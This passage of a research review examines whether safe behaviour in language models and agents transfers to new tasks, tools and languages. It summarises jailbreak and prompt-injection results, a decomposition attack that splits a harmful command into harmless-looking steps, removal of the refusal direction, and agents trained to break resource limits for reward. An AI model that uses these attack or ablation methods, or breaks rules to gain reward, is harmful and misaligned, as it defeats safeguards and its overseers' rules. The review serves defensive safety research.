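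In the Llama model, the success rate of attacks fell from 48.2% to 8.9%, while the best competing method reduced it to 28.1%. But the outer loop holds no family out and takes no trial step, so its objective has no dot product between gradients. As written, it is ordinary multitask training. About 48,000 of the 50,000 examples in the main training set came from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks that Miraj and colleagues also used for testing. The results show that the whole system works well against familiar kinds of attack, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

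Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Jia (2024) meta-trained one on several real domains of text and tested it on others, 22 in all. Eighteen of these were areas of questions on Reddit. In those areas, another model judged the resulting answers better than the human-preferred ones in 62.5 to 70% of cases, depending on the group of domains, compared with 58 to 65% for the best alternative. Jia's method needs no human preferences from the new domain, but it does need example responses from it, and the preferences concerned quality in general. The results are therefore evidence that meta-learning can help language models in new domains, but not that it can do so for safety or without examples.

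### Examples in the prompt

A model may also see examples of the new task after training, in its prompt. For instance, an agent at a company might read records of earlier decisions. Language models can often learn a task from such examples without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that this resembles Blanchard and colleagues' method, which also gives the model a sample from the new domain as an extra input, but without the labels that in-context examples have.

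Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* how many training tasks a model needs before it can solve a new one from examples in its prompt. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial problems. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it.

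One study compared a model's predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first assesses how well each training task fits the examples in the prompt, so it works well only on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the prompt alone and works for any task. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the first method and failed on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions came closer to those of ridge regression.

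The change happened at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more data per task made the model rely more on the tasks it had memorised, while above it the extra data also improved the model on new tasks. The threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with a stronger penalty on large parameters. The memorising method has the lowest possible training loss, so models above the threshold could handle new tasks only because they did not minimise that loss completely.

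Eight random tasks are enough to cover all eight directions in this problem, so the diversity condition for shared features would be met long before the threshold. Yet the network kept memorising even with thousands more tasks.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied the opposite case, in which training tasks are unlimited in number but use only some of the possible directions. In their model, the training tasks come from two groups, each with its own set of directions, and the two sets together span $q$ directions. They proved that a very simple transformer trained on these tasks, given long enough prompts, can handle any mixture of the two groups as well as the noise in the data allows, even though such mixtures have zero probability in training.

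Outside the span the result is quite different. If the directions of the new tasks are tilted away from the span by an angle $\theta$, the squared error approaches

$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. With $q = 10$, a tilt of 30 degrees adds 2.5 to the error and a tilt of 90 degrees adds 10, which is as bad as always predicting zero. The formula describes the limit of infinitely long prompts, so additional examples do not help. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks built like GPT-2, an early language model, including on tasks with curved functions.

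The two studies suggest that a model needs training tasks in every relevant direction and enough different tasks to discourage memorising. Both used small networks trained from scratch on regression. A large language model has learned from so much text that nobody knows which safety tasks, if any, lie outside the span of what it has learned.

### Written descriptions

For a language model, the most natural substitute for examples is an instruction that describes the task, such as "ask the user before you delete a file". In the earlier theory's terms, the instruction takes the place of the distribution $P$. The model has to learn how the right behaviour depends on the instruction, and it can learn this only from many tasks that come with instructions.

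Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, grouped existing datasets by type of task, such as translation or judging the sentiment of a review. They fine-tuned a model called FLAN on written instructions for some types and tested it on a type they had left out. Results on the unseen types improved as they added more types to the training. Fine-tuning on the same data without the instructions worked much less well. In the smaller models, however, training with instructions made results on unseen types worse. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found similar transfer in a smaller model, T0, and wording the instructions for each dataset in several ways improved results further.

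These experiments measured skill at language tasks. A model can understand a safety instruction and still not follow it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that agents made forbidden tool calls even when the system prompt stressed caution. An instruction also helps only in situations the developer foresaw, and attackers deliberately choose framings that nobody foresaw.

### Training on trick questions

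When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, language models sometimes recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to get there. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such puzzles "cunning" questions in *Beyond Routine Compliance*. They suspected that a model trained to notice the catch in these puzzles would also recognise harmful requests worded to look harmless, even if the training taught it nothing about safety.

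Their theory specifies when this should work. It separates the meaning of a prompt from its surface, which includes wording and framing, and treats the model's internal representation as a weighted sum of the two. A disguise changes the surface and leaves the meaning alone, so ideally it would not move the representation. The training questions fall into families of traps, such as false premises or wordplay, and the link between surface and meaning varies from one family to another. This variation covers certain directions in the space of possible surface changes. Wang and colleagues proved that the average distance by which a disguise moves the representation is at most

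$$\rho\left[\frac{\cos\phi}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{E}{\mu}} + L\sin\phi\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the surface change, and $\phi$ is the angle between that change and the directions covered in training. $E$ is the error in recovering the meaning of the training questions, and $\kappa$ measures the variation in training along the covered direction that varies least. $\mu$ is a lower bound on how much the meanings vary within each family, and $L$ is the model's sensitivity to directions the training did not cover.

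If the disguise lies entirely within the covered directions, $\phi$ is zero and better performance on trick questions tightens the bound. When $\phi$ is 90 degrees, only $\rho L$ remains, and the theorem doesn't limit $L$. This coverage condition resembles the result of Kwon and colleagues, in which error also grows with the angle from the training tasks, but here the new framing can come from a subject unrelated to the training questions.

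A second bound also requires the model to already judge the undisguised request correctly and by a clear margin, because resistance to disguise does not help if the model would comply with the plain version.

Wang and colleagues turned posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd questions, into 72,000 training examples. They used these to train three open reasoning models by self-distillation. In this method, the model answers a question, a frozen copy of it receives a hint about the trap in the question, and training moves the model's token probabilities towards those of the copy. The team then fine-tuned both the original and the self-distilled models on 2,538 plainly harmful requests with refusals and 2,538 sensitive but harmless requests with helpful answers. This safety data contained no jailbreaks.

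The table gives the percentage of answers that a separate safety model rated unsafe or controversial on WildJailbreak, one of three test sets.

| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83 | 72 | 83 | 73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82 | 64 | 74 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 47 | 65 | 41 |

Across the three models and three test sets, training on trick questions alone lowered the rate in eight of nine cases, by 9.2 percentage points on average. Models trained on trick questions before safety training did better than models with safety training alone in all nine cases, by 12 points on average. On WildJailbreak, training on trick questions alone worked better than safety training alone for all three models.

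After safety training, the trick-trained models refused 0.8 to 2 percentage points more harmless requests than the others. Training on trick questions alone also lowered scores on a programming test by 4.9 and 6.7 points in two of the models. The benefit was smaller with a much stronger method of safety training, which includes reinforcement learning. The average rate of unsafe or controversial answers then fell only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and it rose in two of nine cases.

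The models' written reasoning casts some doubt on the original explanation. If the training taught the trick-trained models to see through disguises, they should identify the real request more often than the other models. After safety training, they did so about as often, with differences of at most two points. But they were 14 to 16 points more likely to both identify the request and let a safety rule decide the response before they began to plan a harmful answer. The theory does not address this use of a safety rule, and Wang and colleagues did not measure any of the quantities in their bounds, so they offer the theory only as a qualitative explanation.

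*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between judgement and robustness. Training models to give the right moral judgements made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, while reorganising their internal moral categories made them less vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues classed 681 of the trick questions, just under 1%, as related to safety, and they did not repeat the training without these. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison with the original models measures the combined effect of the questions and the self-distillation, so some of the improvement may come from the self-distillation itself. A control model given the same self-distillation on ordinary questions would separate the two effects.

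## Whether safe conduct carries over to new tasks and tools as well as competence does

Safe behaviour may be harder to transfer than ordinary skills such as recognising characters or sorting blood cells, although the theory so far applies the same bounds to both. An agent that has learned to process refunds might handle a new kind of refund correctly but miss that it needs a manager's approval.

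Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that failures to carry safe behaviour over to new tasks are partly inherent, because the link between a task and the safe way of doing it is more complex than the link between the task and simply getting it done. A model could therefore behave safely on every training task and still complete a new one competently but unsafely.

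To test whether safe conduct transfers as well as competence, the researchers compare two students, each of which learns by copying a different teacher. One teacher completes tasks and ignores safety. The other completes the same tasks while staying out of forbidden situations (risk avoidance) or coping with things that go wrong (risk handling). The researchers measure how closely each student matches its teacher on new tasks, rather than comparing rewards, because safety rules change how much reward an agent can earn.

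### How quickly the right behaviour changes between tasks

Their theory concerns the function $K$ that turns a description of a task into the right behaviour for it. The Lipschitz constant of this function is the largest change in behaviour per unit of change in the task:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|}.$$

If the constant is 2, the right behaviours for two tasks 0.1 apart are at most 0.2 apart, so a learner that knows one has a good guess for the other. If the constant is 50, the behaviours may be as much as 5 apart, and knowing the first may help little with the second.

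Slutzky and colleagues work this out for a linear system with a quadratic reward, a standard problem in control engineering. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance such as wind. At each step the reward is $-x_t^{\top}Qx_t - u_t^{\top}Ru_t$, so the agent loses reward when the state strays from zero and when it acts forcefully. The matrix $Q$ is the task, because it specifies how much each kind of straying matters. The cost of acting, $R$, is the same for all tasks.

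In this setting, the best action is always a matrix times the current state. The unsafe controller $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ earns the highest average reward when the disturbances are random with mean zero. The safe controller $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ earns the highest reward in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the disturbances and only their total size has a limit. Slutzky and colleagues assume that the student has learned the training tasks perfectly, so any remaining difficulty comes from the new tasks. Their main theorem is

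$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, so a small $\|A\|$ means the system settles quickly by itself. $\|B\|$ measures how strongly actions can affect the state, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ is large when some actions are only lightly penalised. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is highest when actions are strongest and least penalised in the direction in which the system settles most slowly. The theorem also requires the four fixed matrices to share the same axes, and $\|A\|$ to be well below 1.

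Suppose $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1. The coefficient is then $1/(6\|A\|)$, and the theorem applies as long as $\|A\|$ is below about 0.26. At $\|A\| = 0.1$ the coefficient is about 1.67, so the safe behaviour must change at least 1.67 times as fast as the unsafe one at their steepest points. At $\|A\| = 0.25$ it is about 0.67, so the safe behaviour could change more slowly than the unsafe one, and the theorem does not guarantee a gap.

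A system with a single number as its state shows where the gap comes from. Let $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t + w_t$, with reward $-qx_t^2 - u_t^2$ and $a$ between 0 and 1. The unsafe controller changes fastest near $q = 0$, at a rate of $a/(1-a^2)$. The safe controller works out as

$$u_t = -\frac{q}{1-a}\,x_t \quad \text{for } q \le a(1-a), \qquad u_t = -a\,x_t \quad \text{for larger } q,$$

so it changes at a rate of $1/(1-a)$ at first and then not at all. When $a$ is small, random disturbances die out quickly and the unsafe controller has little reason to act, whatever the task. An adversary can keep pushing in the same direction, so the safe controller has to push back even when straying costs only a little.

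With $a = 0.1$, the safe controller's fastest rate is 11 times the unsafe one's, and with $a = 0.25$ it is 5 times. The theorem guarantees only 1.67 and 0.67 for these systems, so a coefficient below 1 doesn't mean there is no gap.

The same example shows why the Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of difficulty: it depends only on the steepest point, but how hard a function is to learn depends on its whole shape. With $a = 0.1$, the safe controller changes only between $q = 0$ and $q = 0.09$ and is constant from there up to $q = 1$, so a learner could get most tasks right from a few examples. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a surrogate and rely on earlier work to connect it with generalisation.

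In simulations of random systems with four state variables, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the theorem's conditions failed or its coefficient was below 1. In a further simulation, neural networks learned to predict the controllers of systems with ten state variables from 64,000 training tasks and were tested on 16,000 new ones. On the new tasks, the squared error was about 12.7% of the squared size of the correct answer for the safe controller and 0.14% for the unsafe one. But on the training tasks, the network that learned the safe controller had the lower error.

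### A quadcopter and a customer-records agent

The next two experiments move away from linear systems. In the first, small neural networks learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target position, with 30 targets for training and 10 for testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 randomly placed forbidden cubes, and the other coped with an adversary that could push the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight.

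In the second experiment, a language model filled in customer records through a simulated web browser. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. One rule required it to tell the user before saving personal data. Others required a warning just before it entered a suspicious value, such as a phone number without ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date. The student, a small open model called Llama-3.2-1B, was trained on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account with a given name and email address, and tested on six others.

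| Setting | Teacher | Error on new runs of training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, coping with pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The two settings use different units. For the quadcopter, a figure of 100 means a squared error of 1% relative to the teacher's action, so the safe students' errors on new targets were about 1.4% and 1.9%, compared with 0.25% for the unsafe student. These figures don't measure how often a student flew into a forbidden cube. For the records agent, the figures are the percentages of actions that differ from the teacher's.

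The records result is more relevant to language models. The unsafe student did about one percentage point worse on new tasks, while the safe student did more than nine points worse. That is a large drop given that the extra safety steps made the safe teacher's demonstrations only about 14% longer.

Several features of the design make the gap hard to interpret, though. The student never saw the seven rules and had to infer them from the teacher's actions, whereas a company would normally put such rules in the agent's prompt. The score requires an exact match, so a suitable warning worded slightly differently counts as an error. The comparison also lacks a teacher with seven additional rules unrelated to safety, such as a rule about which customers to greet by first name. That teacher might be just as hard to copy on new tasks, in which case the difficulty would come from conditional rules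 in general.

The experiments also don't show whether the safe student was safer than the unsafe one on new tasks. It may well have been, since a student that copies a careful teacher imperfectly could still give many correct warnings. Slutzky and colleagues add that they studied only imitation, and that agents that learn by interacting with an environment might behave differently.

### Reinforcement learning with the rules stated

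Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied agents that learn by interaction, using tasks in which the agent could always reach the goal within the rules but could earn more reward by breaking them. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs either on its own machine or through an outside service. The instructions limit the number of outside requests, but the software does not enforce the limit, and the agent can finish more work by exceeding it.

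One version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was trained with a reward for work alone. Another received the same reward minus a fixed penalty for any run in which it broke a rule. Both were given the applicable rules throughout training and testing, so the experiment tested whether they would follow a stated rule in a new task.

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent broke a rule. The first four rows cover versions trained on tasks with limited resources, and the last row covers versions trained only on software repair.

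| What is new in the test | Original model | Rewarded for work alone | Penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other jobs of the kind used in training | 27 | 75 | 8 |
| A separate allowance for each account | 34 | 81 | 16 |
| Rules about evidence that change during the task | 33 | 47 | 11 |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 58 | 55 | 44 |
| A budget to divide, after training on software repair | 63 | 74 | 63 |

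Safety transferred well to new ways of granting permission. During training, all accounts shared a single allowance. In the second row, each account had its own, so an agent could break the rules while staying under the total. The penalised version rarely did so. When the allowance was generous, it also completed 98.8% of the possible work, almost as much as the version rewarded for work alone (99.1%) and more than the original model (81.2%). It had therefore learned to use its allowance rather than simply avoid outside requests.

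Rewording the rules made little difference. Shen combined two wordings with three limited allowances, including zero, and counted the violations that earned more than any run within the rules could have. The original model committed 10 such violations in 288 attempts, the version rewarded for work committed 135, and the penalised version committed 1.

The tests in the third row are further from the training tasks. The agent has to publish a piece of work together with a test report and an approval. Partway through, the owner changes the testing rule and the terms of approval, so the old report and approval no longer count, even though the work is still correct. A model trained only on allowances had never had to check whether a document was out of date, yet its violation rate was a third of the original model's. Perhaps it had learned to check the current rules before acting.

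This transfer weakened when the tests combined several requirements. In the fourth row, where the owner also withdraws permission to use an outside vendor and later grants new permission with different limits, the penalised version still broke a rule in 44% of attempts. A new line of business usually mattered less. When Shen moved the same underlying task, with its changing evidence rules, to other settings, the penalised version completed it safely in 88% of attempts in a warehouse and 83% in both finance and manufacturing, close to its 89% in the third row. It did much worse only in public services, at 46%, where the original model also did worst, at 27%.

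In the last row, the penalised version broke fewer rules than the version rewarded for work. Both had the same kind of reinforcement learning on the same repair tasks, so the penalty's effect did transfer to budgets. But the penalised version broke exactly as many rules as the original model. A developer who wanted safer budgeting would have gained almost nothing from this training, although the penalty did prevent the extra rule-breaking that the work reward alone would have caused.

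In the release tasks of the third and fourth rows, all three versions completed all the work, so measuring competence alone would have revealed no problem. This fits the claim that agents can carry out new tasks without doing so safely. The result can't show that competence transferred better than safety, because the model could already do the work before any of this training. All the results come from one small model, and each comparison relies on a single trained version.

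### From 55 file-system tasks to eight other kinds of tool

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) report larger gains across tools in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. They defend agents against attackers who split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. For example, a user asks for one function that returns the text of a delete command and another that returns the location of the whole disk, then asks the agent to join the two outputs and run the result.

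Their defence, ReDiR, begins with 55 such attacks on an agent that manages files:

1. Run an attack and stop just before the agent acts on the last request.
2. Give the same model the whole harmful task in one plain request. Keep the answers in which it recognises the harm and ends the task.
3. Train an encoder, which is a lightly adjusted copy of the model, to summarise the split-up conversation in eight vectors. With these vectors added to its input, the unadjusted model should give the same safe answer as in step 2. On harmless tasks, the vectors should leave its predictions as they were.

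When the agent is in use, the encoder reads the conversation again before every action and supplies a fresh set of vectors.

The test covered 295 attacks in eight settings that did not appear in the 55 training attacks, among them databases, a command line, online shops and a discussion site. With ReDiR, the share of successful attacks fell from 59.0% to 6.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.0% to 0% for Ministral-3-8B and from 63.4% to 6.8% for Gemma-4-E4B. With the better of two competing defences, between 15.9% and 33.6% of attacks still succeeded. The agent with ReDiR made no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks, 30 of them in unfamiliar settings.

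Dai and colleagues used command-line and database tasks to choose the number of vectors and other training details, so those two of the eight settings were not completely new. But the transfer doesn't depend on them, since the rate for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 68% to 6% in the other six settings combined.

The training changes only an added encoder and not the agent's own parameters, so without the encoder the agent is as easy to attack as before. Neither competing defence fine-tunes the agent itself on the same safe answers, so we can't tell from the comparison how far ordinary training on the 55 attacks would have transferred.

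Smaller experiments, with 30 attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, suggest that both the training data and the number of vectors matter. The full system stopped every attack. 20% of attacks succeeded when it used one vector instead of eight, and 36.7% succeeded when it used all eight but the safe answers were written by Kimi-K2.5, a different and more capable model. Dai and colleagues explain the Kimi-K2.5 result by arguing that it is easier to steer a model towards something it would say anyway.

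ReDiR transferred much less well to a new kind of attack. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the user is honest and the harmful instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email. The attack success rate fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%, from 17.1% to 11.8% and from 4.1% to 3.5% in the three models. So what the encoder learned holds across tools but is largely specific to harmful goals that a user spreads over several requests.

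### From written refusals to tool calls

Training can also carry over from chat to tools without any added mechanism, as it did in three of the seven models that Nawal and colleagues trained to refuse in writing. Even after training, though, one of the three still fetched web pages for about half of the harmful requests, and the other two did so for nearly 30%.

Another of their experiments may explain why the models differ. Using conversations without tools, they found the direction in each model's internal activity that separates written refusals from compliant answers. They then shifted this activity along that direction at the point where the model either calls a tool or does not. Compared with a shift in a random direction, this reduced calls on harmful requests by 5.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 71.4 in Mistral-Nemo. The training transferred cleanly in these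 three models, and its effect was also smallest in Llama-3.1-8B and largest in Mistral-Nemo. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift increased calls by 11.9 points.

Refusal training may therefore transfer to tools to the extent that a model already uses the same internal signal for both decisions. Three models are too few to establish this, and the other three were uninformative because the push could have shown little or no effect in them.

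Fewer tool calls do not always mean less harm. Before any refusal training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. It often answered from memory instead, and it gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of requests overall. A test of whether safe behaviour transfers to tool use therefore has to count written answers as well as tool calls.

The tool in this study only reads web pages, so even calling it in response to a harmful request changes nothing in the world. Nawal and colleagues leave tools that make payments, send messages or run code to future work.

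### Competence transfers unevenly too

People who claim that safety transfers worse than competence are assuming that competence transfers well. It does transfer well between tasks as similar as creating one customer record and updating another, but often doesn't between tasks that differ more.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They compared 18 openly available models with the versions they had started from, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points in the others. In the most extreme example they give, a programming model gained 30.12 points in programming and lost 23.31 in other subjects.

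These models differed in their data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, code, or knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with the knowledge-based subjects. Training on those subjects helped somewhat with mathematics and code but transferred poorly from one knowledge-based subject to another. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the form of the reasoning, which follows fixed logical steps in mathematics and code but not in law or medicine.

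Competence, like safety, can therefore transfer poorly. A fair comparison has to test both on tasks that differ equally from training, as the experiment with customer records does. If an agent trained in chat misuses tools, we would also want to know how well its ordinary skills carried over to tool use.

A model can also be called safe across domains without showing that its safety transfers to a new one. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) train language models to plan for robots under explicit safety constraints, such as never stacking a block on a fragile one. Their four domains involve stacking blocks, loading a ferry, carrying objects with grippers and tightening nuts. They call safety cross-domain if a single model produces safe plans for every problem in a given collection of domains. This definition doesn't require any domain to be absent from training. A model could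 meet it by learning a separate set of constraints for each of the four domains, which would be useful for a robot but wouldn't show that safety transfers to a fifth.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they test the transfer of different things. One difference is how much the safe action depends on the task. In ReDiR's tests, the safe response to an attack is always to end the task, whether the tool is a database or an online shop, so the agent has to recognise harm in a new setting but does not have to learn a new response. The records agent has to give a different warning for a bad phone number, an impossible date and a missing contact, each at the right moment. In the theorem's terms, the safe behaviour is nearly constant across tasks in ReDiR's tests and changes quickly across tasks for the records agent.

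The same distinction may help to explain why broad traits can carry over to new subjects. Truthfulness requires much the same conduct whether the subject is a medicine or a contract, whereas an approval procedure for medicines has no counterpart in contract law. The traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded in other subjects did carry over to health.

The studies also differ in whether the models could read their rules. Shen's agents could read the current allowance in every task, so their training only had to teach them to look up the limit and respect it. Slutzky and colleagues' student had to infer both the content and the scope of its rules from demonstrations. Shen's results show that written rules help even when their details are new, but his agents still failed often when several rules changed during one task, although the instructions contained everything they needed.

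Transfer also depends on what the model can do before the training. ReDiR's safe answers come from the model, which recognises the harmful task once someone states it plainly. The encoder only has to bring out this judgement in conversations that obscure the task. Nawal and colleagues also started with models that had already learned to refuse. The records student, by contrast, had to learn company-specific rules that general text would not have taught it. We should expect transfer to be easier for harms that a model already understands than for local procedures it has never seen.

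This suggests that a developer's choice of training method depends on the kind of safety required. Training in a few settings may be enough if the safe response is the same everywhere, especially if the training otherwise resembles deployment. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, added tools to chat training even though the conversations never used them. When the safe response depends on the details of each task, the agent needs to be given the rules at the time of use and to have practised on combinations of them beforehand.

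Two changes to the records experiment would test this account. Researchers could put the seven rules in the student's prompt, in both training and testing, to see how much of the nine-point gap arises because the student has to infer them. They could also replace the rules with seven equally complex ones about style or filing, which would show how much of the gap depends on the rules being about safety.

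## Whether models use the same internal features for different harms and languages

ReDiR's results would make sense if models use some of the same features to detect harmful database commands and harmful file operations. Researchers have looked for such shared features in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. They have compared different kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech, and different languages.

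### Tasks that are transformations of each other

In *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Mulitple Task Learning*, Ben-David and Schuller (2003) gave an early answer to Caruana's question of what makes tasks related. They compared the distributions that generate the tasks' examples, whereas previous work had assumed that a given learning algorithm would produce similar results on related tasks.

Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the distributions of labelled examples in two tasks, and $\mathcal{T}$ for a set of transformations fixed in advance. As Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2014) state the definition in *Task-group Relatedness and Generalization Bounds for Regularized Multi-task Learning*, the tasks are related if some $\tau$ in $\mathcal{T}$ turns one distribution into the other:

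$$P_1 = \tau(P_2) \quad \text{or} \quad P_2 = \tau(P_1).$$

For example, suppose task 1 is refusing harmful requests in English, task 2 is refusing them in Thai, and $\tau$ is translation from Thai into English. Translation doesn't change whether the model should refuse, so if $g$ is the right refusal rule for English, $g(\tau(x))$ is the right rule for a Thai request $x$. A model that has learned $g$ then only has to learn $\tau$. A language model may have already learned something close to $\tau$ in pretraining, in which case it might need no safety examples in Thai.

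The definition is useful only if the set of transformations $\mathcal{T}$ is small, because otherwise almost any two tasks would count as related. Tasks that differ by translation or rewording fit the definition well, but fraud and hate speech don't, since no simple rewriting turns requests about one into requests about the other.

When the definition does apply, it gives a stronger guarantee than Baxter's bound on the average error. *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* points out that Ben-David and Schuller's bounds hold for each task separately.

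Zhang, Tao and colleagues measure relatedness by how success on some tasks changes the chance of failure on others. Suppose a model generalises badly to new legal requests in 20% of training runs, but in only 5% of the runs in which it generalises well to new medical ones. The difference is −15 percentage points, and a negative value means success on one task makes failure on the other less likely. The measure depends on the tasks, the functions the model can learn and how it is trained. Two tasks can therefore be related for one model and unrelated for another, which is a good reason to examine the model itself.

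### Finding and testing a direction

For every token it reads, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers at each layer. These numbers are its activations, and we can treat each list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To look for a harm feature, researchers run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

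$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result $v$ is a direction in this space. Researchers can check whether new harmful requests lie further along $v$ than harmless ones. If they do, the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful. A probe makes the same check using a direction fitted by a simple classifier. Researchers can also add $v$ to the activations on a harmless request and see whether the model refuses it. Or they can remove the direction from the activations on a harmful request by replacing each activation $x$ with $x - (x\cdot\hat{v})\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction.

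Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used such methods in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to show that removing one direction largely switches off refusal and leaves most other abilities intact. Removing this direction is now a standard research technique. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used it in *Who Pays More for Safety?* to make versions of four large models that lack the main effect of their safety training.

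Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Harmfulness can be read at the last token of the user's request, and refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, the fixed text that the software inserts to mark where the answer begins. Because a model has to recognise harm before it can refuse because of it, training that strengthens a single direction for refusal may not improve safety on every subject.

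### A general harm signal and its additions

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked how much of a model's harm signal is common to all subjects. They wrote pairs of requests that differ in harmfulness but little else, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They had 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm and another 100 drawn from all of them. From these they computed a harm vector $v_c$ for each category and a general harm vector $v_g$, then removed the general part from each category's vector:

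$$r_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g.$$

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the general vector is $(5,0)$ and the fraud vector is $(3,4)$. The fraud vector then splits into a shared part, $(3,0)$, and a residual, $(0,4)$, which is at right angles to the general vector. The residual might represent a kind of harm specific to fraud, or just that the request is about money and identity documents.

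Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations of three models as the models processed harmless requests, and asked them whether each request could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content made the models answer yes much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including fraud, malware and economic harm, had little or no effect, so they seem to represent mostly the subject matter. Ranking the categories by effect size gave nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

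The effect on refusal was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the residual for hate raised the rate of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised those judgements by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of the requests. A residual that changes a model's judgements of harm may therefore have little effect on whether it refuses.

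Park and colleagues also added residuals at one layer and measured the activations at later ones. Most residuals moved the later activations towards the general harm vector more than random directions did, so later layers appear to turn some category-specific signals into the general one. This could help transfer, because a refusal mechanism that responds only to the general signal would still react to harms that first produce a category-specific signal.

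These experiments added residuals to harmless requests but did not remove them from harmful ones, so they can't show whether a model needs the residuals to refuse. They do suggest that transfer is more likely for some subjects than others. If the harm in fraud requests is represented almost entirely by the general signal, refusal training on other subjects has a good chance of covering fraud. For hate speech, such training might leave out part of what the model uses to recognise the harm.

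### When the feature survives and the refusal does not

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less. When Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B how to rob a bank, it declined. After brief training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, it began to write a plan, though it still declined when trained for the same amount on school mathematics problems instead. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* examines whether a model that has started to comply can no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or still can but has stopped acting on the distinction.

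The researchers fitted probes to eight chat models before any fine-tuning, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Keeping the probes fixed matters because a new probe might find the information in a different form that the rest of the model could no longer use. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

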